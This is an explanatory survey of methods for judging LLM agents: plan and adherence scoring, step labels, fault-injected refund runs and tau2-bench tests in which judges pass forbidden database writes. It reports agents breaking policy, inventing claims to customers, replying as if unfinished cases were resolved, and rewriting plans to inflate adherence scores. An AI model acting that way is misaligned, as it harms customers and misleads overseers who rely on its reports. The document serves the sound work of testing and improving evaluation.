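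All four models solved fewer problems without the plan. Deleting only the reproduction or validation phase generally did more harm than deleting the whole plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan missing only the reproduction phase, because they followed the incomplete plan instead of their own habit of reproducing the bug. The result is less clear for DeepSeek-R1, because in 349 runs without the reproduction phase it wrote malformed tool calls, an error that has little to do with planning.

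Across all four models, Liu and colleagues found 31 cases in which a model consistently fixed a bug without the plan and failed with it. Typically, the agent with the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept trying to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and patched the code correctly, although the team warns that the model may have memorised the fix during training.

### Hiding the execution from the plan judge

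A judge should score a plan based on what the agent knew when it wrote the plan. Suppose the refund plan was sound but the payment system was down. A judge that also reads the error message may lower the plan's score for lacking a fallback. If the refund instead reaches the right customer, the judge may overlook a missing eligibility check. In both cases the plan score partly repeats the outcome score, which defeats the purpose of scoring the plan separately.

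GPA's plan judge receives the whole record, along with a warning that any reference to the execution is "an immediate failure of your task". The execution may still affect the score even if the judge leaves it out of its written explanation, since a model's stated reasons need not be its real ones.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, use a similar prompt, but their judge sees only the user's goal, the available tools and the initial plan, not the execution. It checks whether the plan covers the whole goal, uses suitable tools in ways they allow, has clear steps in the right order, uses information the agent already has, and is efficient. The prompt defines all four score levels. A separate call scores adherence to the plan. That judge sees the actions but has instructions to ignore both the quality of the plan and the success of the task.

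However, a judge that can't see the execution can't assess revised plans. GPA's plan prompt gives the example of an agent that wrote the same plan again after two of its steps had failed, a mistake nobody could recognise from the plan alone. A reasonable compromise is to show the judge only the record up to the moment the agent wrote each plan. Neither team reports scoring the same plans with and without the execution, so we don't know how much hindsight changes the scores.

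Plan scores from the 2026 prompt hardly predicted success when Oota and colleagues tested them on ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks such as heating a tomato and throwing it away. The judge was Gemma-4-26B, a small open model. The correlation between a plan's score and success on the task was never stronger than 0.181, so plan scores accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success.

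Plan quality may matter more than this weak correlation suggests. All but one of the average plan scores were above 2.4 out of 3, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Success in these tasks also depends on where the objects are, which the agent often can't know in advance. A stronger judge might detect differences that this one missed. Still, a coach that rewarded these plan scores would have trained the agents on something that barely affected their results.

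### Whether agents do what they planned

In the same study, agents wrote a plan and then took one action at a time. They could see the plan but didn't have to follow it. A rule-based program then matched the plan's steps to the actions. It counted a plan as followed only if every checkable step appeared in the planned order, with extra actions allowed in between.

| Share of runs that kept the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
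|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1%. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they fully followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more. Part of this decline comes from the scoring method, because missing a single step counts as failure and longer plans have more steps to miss.

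It is also hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two people independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.35. The program's kappa with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34. People could reasonably disagree about one published run, in which the plan was to carry two pillows to a sofa one after the other. The agent took the first pillow, tried to take the second as well, then put the first on the sofa and went back for the second.

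Coarser steps are easier to check. Liu and colleagues label each action with a phase of the standard plan, using code, and calculate plan compliance (PC) from three parts:

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. POC is the share that appear in the right order, going by when each phase first occurs. PPF is the share of phases in the run that were planned, so it falls when the agent does other things. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops covers two of the four planned phases, in order and without extras. Its PPC and POC are 0.5, its PPF is 1, and its compliance is about 0.63. Phase labels from two annotators and the labeling code agreed almost perfectly on 320 sampled actions, with a kappa of 0.99. But a score based on four broad phases can't show whether the agent opened the file it had planned to open.

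High compliance also doesn't always mean good work. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests, which is useful but lowers PPF because the plan doesn't mention it. Compliance was significantly higher in successful runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini it was slightly higher in failed runs, though that could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug when it was easy and follow the plan when it was hard, so its compliance partly reflected the bug's difficulty.

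Oota and colleagues also built programs that force an agent to work the way it planned, which gives some idea of how much adherence helps. With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, success was 48% when the agent could drift from its plan and 56% when it had to follow a fixed plan exactly. Success rose to 63% when the agent revised the rest of the plan after each step, and to 84% when a coordinator split the task into subgoals for separate workers. On WebArena, the fixed plan did worse than letting the agent drift, at 37% against 47%. Rigid adherence therefore gave mixed results, and the larger gains came from revising the plan or dividing the task.

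The study's headline figure of 92% on ALFWorld comes from a version that tries about three plans per task and has a judge choose the best run. Three free-form attempts with the same kind of judge reached 53%, so extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain.

### Six judges against one

Jia and colleagues tested their judges on *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 841 errors that four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked in 148 agent records. Each error is labeled with a category, a location, the evidence, a description and a level of impact. The categories cover reasoning (such as inventing a tool's output), planning and coordination (such as drifting from the goal), and system execution (such as a missing access key). The records come from agents answering research questions from the GAIA benchmark and from agents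 fixing software. In May 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to get both the category and the location right.

The main GPA test used the GAIA records. Jia and colleagues developed their prompts on 58 of them and tested on the other 59, which contain 281 annotated errors. The judge model was Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025. Three people read the judges' output and decided whether it identified each annotated error and cited the right place in the record. For comparison, the team ran TRAIL's own single-judge prompt, with and without a description of how the agent system works.

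| | Six GPA judges, flags pooled | Single judge | Single judge with system description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 267 (95.0%) | 151 (53.7%) | 154 (54.8%) |
| Errors located | 241 (85.8%) | 87 (31.0%) | 138 (49.1%) |

The six judges together missed 14 errors. The results by impact level imply that none of these was among the 129 errors that the annotators had rated as high-impact.

These location figures are not comparable with some other results on TRAIL. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which tests another system on the dataset, defines localisation accuracy as the share of places the judge points to that match an annotated error. A judge that points everywhere would score badly on that measure but very well on the share of annotated errors it locates.

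For each separate judge, recall is the share of the errors belonging to its measure that it found, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. People had assigned every annotated error to one or more measures beforehand, with an average of two measures per error. The second column of figures below is calculated from the published precision and recall. "Human agreement" is the share of runs in which the judge and a person gave the same score on a three-level scale.

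| Judge | Errors belonging to it | Errors it flagged | Precision | Recall | Share located | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 140 | 152 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 88% |
| Execution efficiency | 119 | 146 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 36% |
| Plan adherence | 65 | 111 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 86% |
| Plan quality | 14 | 27 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 70% |
| Tool selection | 104 | 156 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 87% |
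| Tool calling | 128 | 141 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 73% |

The tool-calling judge found nearly every tool-calling error but cited the right location for only 41% of them. That would be enough for a critique of the whole run, but not for scoring each action, which requires identifying the call that went wrong.

### What pooling explains

Individually, none of the six judges did much better than the single judge. The tool selection judge found the most errors, 156 of the 281 annotated, while the single judge with the system description found 154. Pooling the six judges' results raised the total to 267, since an error counted as found if any of them had flagged it.

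The separate measures are still useful. Pooling helps only if the judges find different errors, and these did. If the six judges had the same hit rates but missed errors independently of one another, together they would have found about 97% of the errors, close to the actual 95%.

The obvious control would be to run the single judge six times and pool its flags, but Jia and colleagues don't report doing this. Six runs would find between 55% of the errors, if every run missed the same ones, and about 99%, if the misses were independent. The figure is almost certainly below 99%, because the same model with the same prompt tends to overlook the same things, and the GPA judges mostly repeated their scores when the team ran them again. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from dividing up the work and how much from reading the record six times.

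The GPA judges' prompts also included one or two labelled examples of the errors to look for, while the single judge had to find each error, locate it and sort it into one of more than 20 categories. These differences make the test weaker evidence that these particular measures are the right ones. They hardly matter for choosing between the two setups, since six focused prompts clearly worked better than one broad prompt.

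A bigger gap is the lack of a false alarm count. A judge that flagged every step would find 100% of the errors. Jia and colleagues say their precision figures are probably too low, because the judges also flagged real errors that TRAIL's annotators had missed, and these flags counted as mistakes. But their accuracy figures, published alongside, only add up if the calculation covers only the 281 annotated errors. If so, a flag counted as wrong marks a real error that belongs to another measure, and a flag on a good step isn't counted at all. The test therefore shows that the judges miss few errors, but not how often they criticise sound work. Both figures matter for coaching, because an agent trained on false alarms learns to avoid good actions.

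### The weak spot: plan quality

The plan-quality judge has the lowest precision and recall of the six judges, and there is little evidence about it. It found 10 of 14 errors and located eight of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is roughly 45% to 88%. On the development records, which the team used to write the prompts, it had found 15 of 17 errors.

The plan-quality judge's precision of 0.37 makes it look worse than it is, because plan errors are rare in this dataset and even a few wrong flags outnumber the correct ones. The judge flagged 27 annotated errors, of which 10 belonged to plan quality and 17 to other measures. The tool-calling judge also flagged 17 errors that belonged to other measures, but its precision is 0.88 because there were 128 tool-calling errors to find. Jia and colleagues attribute the plan-quality judge's low precision to the small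 sample, and this calculation largely supports that explanation.

More worryingly, people and the judge often disagreed about how good a plan was, giving the same score on 70% of runs, against 86% for plan adherence. Agreement was lower only for execution efficiency, at 36%, where the judge tended to be harsher than people. Jia and colleagues suspect that the judge marked runs down for errors unrelated to efficiency.

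The high figure for adherence is hard to compare with the kappa of 0.35 between the two people in Oota and colleagues' study because the tasks were different. GPA's judge graded adherence on a scale, in records with clearly labelled plans, while Oota and colleagues asked for a yes or no on whether the whole structure had been preserved. The human scores in the GPA test also came from one annotator whose work another verified, so they don't show how closely two people working separately would have agreed. It is too early to conclude that models judge adherence better than people do.

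### Missing plans and changing plans

Many agents don't write a plan that a judge can score. Jia and colleagues therefore dropped the plan measures for the software-fixing agent in TRAIL and for Snowflake Intelligence, a commercial data-analysis agent. They kept logical consistency and execution efficiency for both, and tool calling for the software agent. On 17 runs of Snowflake Intelligence, the judges' scores matched human scores 76% of the time for consistency and 88% for efficiency. When a record has no labelled plan, the GPA prompts allow a judge to look for one in the agent's reasoning or to-do list, but not to reconstruct one from its actions. This restriction is sensible, because an agent would always score perfectly on adherence to a plan derived from what it did.

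Requiring agents to write plans can make them perform worse. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) varied how often Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, had to plan while playing a survival game and searching a partly hidden network, with 100 runs in each. The agent did better when it planned at moderate intervals than when it planned before every action or not at all. Constant replanning made it backtrack more and switch between subgoals more often. Newer models may cope better, but it would be a mistake to require a plan at every step just to give the judge something to read.

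The other objection is that good agents change their plans. Both GPA and the 2026 prompts therefore judge adherence against the plan in force at the time. This is fair to an agent that learns something new, but it also lets an agent score well by rewriting its plan to match whatever it is about to do. When Oota and colleagues' agents revised the remaining plan after every step, they completed 100% of their planned steps on ALFWorld, but those using DeepSeek-V4 succeeded at 63% of the tasks.

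To close the loophole, a judge has to assess the decision to replan as well as the adherence that follows. Paglieri and colleagues give a definition that could serve as the standard. The advantage of replanning in a situation c is the expected improvement from switching to a new plan:

A_plan(c) = E[V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)]

V is the reward the agent can expect from that point on under each plan. Replanning is worthwhile if this advantage outweighs the added computation, delay and instability. The agent never calculates A_plan, and a judge couldn't calculate it exactly, but a judge can assess whether the new plan was enough of an improvement to justify the change, given what the agent had just learned. At the refund desk, moving the eligibility check ahead of the payment clearly justifies a change of plan, but dropping the check because the customer seems impatient doesn't, even if the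 agent then follows its new plan perfectly.

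## What a process score measures

Scoring the plan and the execution separately still leaves open what makes a single step good. Suppose a judge gives the refund agent's call to `issue_refund` a 6 out of 10. That number could stand for any of four things:

1. Soundness: how sensible the step was, given what the agent knew when it took it.
2. Contribution: how much the step helped to bring about the result.
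3. Compliance: whether the step followed the procedure that the agent had to follow.
4. Economy: whether the step was worth its cost in time, money and the customer's patience.

All four are high on a clean run, so it hardly matters which one the judge is scoring. They differ mainly on runs where the outcome score is misleading, which are the runs process scores are meant for.

### Where the four come apart

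The entries in this table follow from the definitions and are not measurements.

| Case | Soundness | Contribution | Compliance | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess: a coding agent changes a line it doesn't understand, and the tests pass | low | high | no rule applies | high |
| Broken tool: the agent requests the right refund, but the payment system is down | high | none | high | high, since the call was worth trying |
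| Repaired error: the agent misreads the price as €8, notices, and refunds €80 | low, then high | none, then high | high | slightly low |
| Skipped check: the agent refunds the right €80 without checking eligibility | debatable | high | low | high |

Soundness is debatable in the last case because the agent had read the order and the policy and may have had good reason to expect the customer to be eligible. Economy is higher than on a clean run because the agent made one fewer call. A judge that averages all four would rate this as decent work, and an agent that trains on the average could learn to skip the check.

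Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, avoid averaging for this reason. They score a run's result, efficiency, service to the customer and "procedural integrity" separately, and a violation in either of the last two disqualifies the run even if the result is right. They tested three agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail requests, with GPT-5 as the judge. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained a violation, such as a false statement to the customer or a forbidden action. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all four of its attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24% when runs with violations counted as failures.

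The same study shows why economy needs its own score. GPT-5 took four to five times as long as the other two agents, but it made the fewest redundant calls. Mistral-Large-3 was the fastest and, on retail tasks, the most wasteful.

Lucky guesses are also common enough to matter. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) graded 1,136 runs in which coding agents had produced a patch that passed the tests, and rated 122 of them (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", meaning that a weak process happened to work. It kept these separate from runs that took an unusual but valid route. A judge that only measures how closely a run resembles known good ones would confuse the two, and would teach agents to avoid good new ideas.

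### One label for everything

Anyone who labels steps by hand has to decide these cases somehow. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had human experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as +1, 0 or −1. The runs came from five models working on research questions, tool use and customer service. Their rules settle most of the cases in the table:

- A step that is correct and clearly advances the task gets +1, and so does finding and correcting an earlier error.
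- A reasonable step with little effect gets 0. This includes a failure that the agent couldn't have avoided, such as a valid web address that returns an error.
- A wrong or harmful step gets −1. This includes breaking a policy and repeating a failed action without changing anything.
- After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

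These rules are workable, but the resulting score mixes all four meanings. A sound refund request that fails because the payment system is down gets 0, the same as padding. A refund issued without the eligibility check gets −1 for compliance, although it produced the whole result. Under the last rule, the reply to the customer probably gets −1 as well, even though it is true and she needs the information. A coach that trains on these labels would need the critique to explain which meaning determined each score.

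People can apply the rules fairly consistently. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They could consult official solutions and labels suggested by three strong models, which probably raised their agreement, although their final labels matched the models' labels only 67–72% of the time.

The labels also show that an outcome score describes individual steps poorly. Depending on the type of task, 4–14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, and 26–64% of the steps in failed runs were correct. Averaging the step labels can also be misleading. The weakest agent, Qwen3-4B, succeeded least often but still had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up on difficult tasks before it could make many mistakes. Fan, Chen and colleagues therefore also measure whether a judge finds the first error.

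### Giving progress a fixed meaning

Another approach is to define one of the four meanings so tightly that people and judges can apply it in the same way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, did this for contribution. Their agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The team split 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on the one before, and collected over 67,000 human labels. Annotators answered four questions about each step, in this order:

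1. Which subgoal does the step target, if any?
2. Is that subgoal feasible in the current environment?
3. Did the step make progress on it?
4. Did the step complete it for the first time?

In one example, the agent has to add a slide to the end of a presentation. Clicking the New Slide button targets that subgoal. The click makes progress if the slide appears or the task otherwise advances, and it completes the subgoal if the slide is then fully in place.

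Progress here means an observable change, so an attempt isn't enough. Checking one's work normally counts only if it reveals a mistake or changes what the agent does next. This makes the label reliable but dangerous as the only reward, because an agent trained on it would learn to stop checking. At the refund desk, an eligibility check that comes back positive changes nothing in the shop's records, so a judge could fairly mark it as no progress. The remedy is to add "confirm eligibility" by hand as its own subgoal, so that the score also covers compliance.

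The feasibility label deals with the broken tool. If the menu option the agent needs doesn't exist, the step is labeled "not feasible" and automatically "no progress", and the record shows that the environment was at fault. But at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the test, scored lower on feasibility than on any other label. The table gives the results as macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

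| Label | Second human | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed | 97.6 | 94.3 |

A judge that called every subgoal feasible would score about 46 on the second row, so 61.9 is not a strong result. Humans marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the judge marked only 5.1%. The judge marked 9.7% with reasoning switched off, so reasoning made it more likely to call a subgoal feasible. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective, since an option may look missing until the right submenu is open. That explains some of the gap, but the two humans agreed with each other far better than the judge did with either label.

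For a coach, this means a strong judge is almost as good as a person at reporting which milestones an agent reached. It is less reliable at judging whether a particular step helped, and it often counts failure at something impossible as the agent's fault.

The number of steps per completed subgoal also measures an agent's efficiency. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 4.9 steps for each subgoal it completed, Claude Sonnet 5 needed 9.9 and Minimax M3 needed 21.2. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task but spent 59 consecutive steps on irrelevant actions along the way. Step counts are only a rough measure of efficiency, though. Kimi K3 took only 42 steps per task but produced about 126,000 tokens of output, far more than any other agent, possibly because it packed several actions into each step.

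### Four hundred refunds

Human labels are an unreliable standard for testing judges, because people also disagree about process. Mohammadi avoided using human labels by introducing the faults himself. In his simulated refund desk, a script plays the agent and follows the shop's procedure perfectly. A program then changes one thing in the script and runs it again, so every tool result is real. Each faulty run has a fault-free original that differs from it only by the fault and its consequences.

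The judges assessed 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. In 175 of the faulty runs the fault was silent, meaning the customer still got the right refund or the case still went to a human. In the other 125 it was loud, meaning the result was wrong. For each fault type, the last two columns show how many of the 50 faults each of two judges flagged. Both judges were Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from 2024. One read only the customer's request and the agent's reply. The other read every step and was told to check each one.

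| Fault | Silent or loud | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool: looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | silent | no | 17 | 50 |
| Invented argument: requests the policy for a made-up item | silent | no | 17 | 50 |
| Skipped check: refunds without confirming eligibility | half and half | no | 37 | 50 |
| Ignored result: refunds more than the authorised amount | loud | no | 38 | 50 |
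| Early stop: promises to get back to the customer, and stops | loud | yes | 50 | 48 |
| Invented promise: adds a false sentence to the reply | silent | yes | 25 | 9 |

If an agent skips a check before issuing a refund, the amount is still correct when the customer is owed the full price. The mistake shows up when the shop charges a restocking fee, because the agent refunds the full price without deducting the fee.

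The reply-only judge flagged 184 of the 300 faults (61%), but that figure overstates how well it detects faults. For the first four fault types, the reply is identical to the one in the clean original, so the judge read the same text in both cases. It flagged 37 of the 50 skipped checks because it tends to flag replies of that sort, and it flagged the clean originals just as often. Across all 100 clean runs, it raised 33 false alarms.

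Paired discrimination removes this effect. For each faulty run i, take the judge's verdict (1 if it flags the run, 0 if it doesn't), subtract its verdict on the clean original, and average the differences:

Δ = (1/n) · Σ (flag_i − flag_i,clean)

A judge that always catches the fault and never flags the original gets +1. A judge that ignores the fault gets 0, however many runs it flags. The clean originals of 251 faults were among the 100 clean runs, so n is 251. Working back from the published rates, the sum looks like this:

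| Fault | Pairs | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four types that leave the reply unchanged | 151 | 0 | +151 |
| Early stop | 50 | +33 | +48 |
| Invented promise | 50 | +8 | +9 |
| Total | 251 | +41 | +208 |
| Paired discrimination | | +0.16 | +0.83 |

Subtracting the overall false alarm rate from the detection rate would give the reply-only judge 28 points, which is still too high. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean full refunds, 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 clean cases where the shop had already paid, but none of the other 50 clean cases. Many of the faults happened to be in the kinds of case it often flagged even when clean. Comparing each faulty case with its own original corrects for this.

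Separating silent from loud faults doesn't solve the problem either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, but the paired figures are +0.39 and +0.05. When Mohammadi repeated the test in October 2026 on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge's detection rate on the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The judge had never been able to find these faults, but the drop made it look as if it had got much worse at finding them.

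The step-checking judge caught 257 of the 300 faults and raised no false alarms. Given the same instructions, a third judge, the still smaller Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. It caught 99% of the faults, more than any other judge, but its paired discrimination was −0.01. Even so, it named the right step in 222 of its 297 detections, so a judge can apparently locate faults without being able to distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

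### What the step-checking judge missed

The judge's main weakness is that it misses most invented promises. The program added one of four false sentences to the agent's reply. The judge flagged the one about a €10 voucher all eight times, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled her subscription, which no tool result mentions. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. A majority vote over three verdicts didn't help, because the judge mostly made the same mistake each time. A separate check of the reply against the tool results might do better, but nobody has tested one here.

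The judge was also better at detecting faults than at classifying them. It gave the wrong type for 74 of the 257 faults it found, and called most of the invented arguments "wrong tool". These errors are harmless in a score, but a coach that passed the critique on to the agent would be giving it a wrong diagnosis for more than a quarter of those faults, although some of the types overlap.

Mohammadi also showed the same model every step but asked it to judge only the reply. Its paired discrimination fell from +1.00 to +0.69 on the four types of breach that leave the reply unchanged. It still caught all 100 refunds that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools, which had no effect on the money. A judge may therefore notice only the breaches that look likely to affect the result, unless the prompt asks about procedure.

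A program with eight rules and no language model reached +0.60. It caught every fault of four types but none of the other two, because no rule checked for pointless lookups or checked the reply. Mohammadi later added a rule that requires the exact order of steps, which caught all 50 cases of a wrong tool without a false alarm on the clean runs. But when a real model did the agent's job, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed. Anthropic warns that requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls is brittle in this way.

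These results come from only one simulated desk, with one fault per run and two small judges. Zero false alarms in 100 clean runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 requests and makes a mistake in 50. The step-checking judge would catch about 43 of the mistakes, but at a false alarm rate of 3.6% it would also flag 34 of the 950 good runs, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. At the same rate, 91% of the reply-only judge's flags would be wrong.

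Real mistakes were also harder to catch than artificial ones. Qwen2.5-14B handled 60 requests as the agent, and 13 of its runs were faulty under the rules, all because it stopped early. When the same model judged the steps, it flagged only 6 of these 13 runs, compared with 44 of the 50 artificial early stops in the same session. In the seven it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order, then replied as if it had resolved the case. An agent's own account of its work may sway a judge.

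### Forbidden writes on tau2-bench

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested judges on unscripted agents by running 2,160 customer-service episodes on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents. The benchmark scores each episode by comparing the final database and the required actions with a correct answer. GPT-4.1 mini also judged every episode twice from the transcript, without seeing the correct answer or the company's policy.

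The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of episodes. The reason is simple:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passes | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Benchmark fails | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |

The judge passed almost every episode. A judge that passed all of them would have repeated its own verdicts 100% of the time and agreed with the benchmark on 53.4% of episodes, so the real judge's 56.2% agreement shows very little ability to tell good work from bad.

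The benchmark could be wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic verdicts. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and made the right decision about whether to change the database. After they weighted the sample to represent all the episodes, the benchmark agreed with them about the task 82% of the time and the judge 58%. In 39.9% of episodes the judge passed work that the humans had failed, and in 1.8% it failed work that they had passed.

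The most serious mistakes were forbidden writes, where the agent changed the database although the policy required it to refuse. In one episode, a customer asks an airline to cancel a reservation she isn't entitled to cancel. The agent cancels it, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the episode. The judge passed all 11 forbidden writes in the sample, even when its prompt included the full policy.

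A simple rule caught every forbidden write. For each task, the rule looks up in the benchmark whether the right response involves changing the database, then checks whether the database changed. It couldn't have missed a forbidden write, because Im counted one only if the database had changed when the benchmark expected no change. A fairer test is the 53 episodes in which the humans found the agent's decision about the database wrong. The rule caught 24 of those. Most of the ones it missed were expected changes with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

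The rule is also harder to use outside a benchmark. Im suggests that companies specify for each type of request whether it should lead to a change. But a refund request should lead to a change only if the customer is eligible, so the company would need to decide correctly whether she is eligible before it could apply the rule.

### A stronger judge and a stricter one

Im repeated the test on the 120 labelled episodes, using the full transcripts and two larger judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column of the table, calculated from his counts, resembles paired discrimination, except that the good and bad episodes come from different tasks. It describes only this sample, which was chosen to include many episodes where the evaluators disagreed.

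| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Catch rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 | +0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 | +0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 | +0.23 |
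| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 | +0.42 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 | +0.59 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly a better judge than the GPT-4.1 models, so results from small or old judges shouldn't be too discouraging. But it still passed more than half of the forbidden writes, and overall it did about as well as a rule based on two facts.

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes but rejected 40 of the 55 episodes that the humans considered entirely correct. Im concludes that the policy made the model stricter without making it better at telling correct episodes from incorrect ones.

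That may be right, but the judge and the humans may also have been measuring different things. The two annotators found it hard to agree on compliance, so they settled on a rule that an episode complies if its final state does, even if the agent made missteps and corrected them. Even with this rule, their kappa was only 0.31. A judge that reads the policy and checks every step would flag many such missteps, so some of the 40 rejections could be real breaches of procedure that the humans had agreed to overlook. Finding out would require checking those 40 episodes against the policy.

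The same doubt applies to Cao and colleagues' finding that 27–78% of successes contain a hidden violation, since their GPT-5 judge also had the policy. The judge had the correct answer to each task too, which should have helped, and the team examined 131 cases by hand. Still, the upper end of that range would be easier to believe alongside a false alarm rate.

### What lenient judges do to training

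Most of these judges give too much credit. Fan, Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on their step labels and found that the models strongly favoured positive labels and had trouble telling harmless exploratory steps from mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated what was feasible on a computer, and GPT-4.1 mini passed nearly every customer-service episode. But Llama-3.1-8B rejected everything, and GPT-5.6 Sol became harsh as soon as it had a policy to apply. A developer therefore can't assume that a new judge with a new prompt will be lenient, or that it will be harsh.

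A lenient judge that adds two points to every score doesn't affect training with GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward. A judge harms training when it gives the same score to attempts of different quality, because the agent then has nothing to learn from.

If a lenient judge fails just one attempt out of eight, that attempt gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others about +0.4. The judge's rare objections therefore have the most influence, so their accuracy matters most. GPT-4.1 mini failed only 95 of Im's 2,160 episodes, but 78 of those verdicts (82%) matched the benchmark's. An agent could learn something from such a judge, but it would learn slowly and get almost no feedback about forbidden writes.

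False alarms do more harm when they are concentrated in certain types of request. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged most clean full refunds but hardly any clean escalations to a human, except where the shop had already paid. GRPO would largely cancel out this bias because it compares each refund only with other attempts at the same request. MAPPA's batch-wide average would not, so training would weaken whatever the agent does when it correctly pays a customer. This may have happened in MAPPA's classification runs. Testing the judge on a few hundred pairs of clean and deliberately damaged runs, sorted by type of request, would reveal the problem before training starts.

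## Writing the rubric

A judge's verdicts depend heavily on its rubric. In Im's test, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected far more correct episodes when its prompt contained the company's policy. A policy document makes a poor rubric because the judge has to decide what to check and how much each breach matters, decisions that a rubric's writer makes in advance.

### Five criteria for a careful refund

Suppose the online shop wants a judge to assess whether its agent "handled the refund carefully". Two people could read the same run and reasonably disagree about that. These five criteria leave less room for disagreement:

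1. Identity: the agent retrieved the customer's account before it issued the refund.
2. Policy: the agent read the policy for the item in the order.
3. Eligibility: the eligibility check returned "eligible" before the refund.
4. Amount: the refund equals the price minus any fee in the shop's policy.
5. Reply: every claim in the reply to the customer matches a tool result.

Each criterion has a yes-or-no answer that depends only on the record and the shop's policy. Code can check the first four, so only the reply needs a model to score it.

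The table scores two short runs under four rules. In run A, the agent skips the eligibility check but does everything else properly. In run B, it checks eligibility and refunds the right amount, but never reads the policy and promises the customer a voucher that doesn't exist. The weighted rule gives eligibility 0.4, the amount 0.3 and the other criteria 0.1 each. The cap limits a run's score to 0.3 if it fails on eligibility.

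| Scoring rule | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Eligibility and amount weigh more | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Equal weights, with the cap | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All five criteria required | 0 | 0 |

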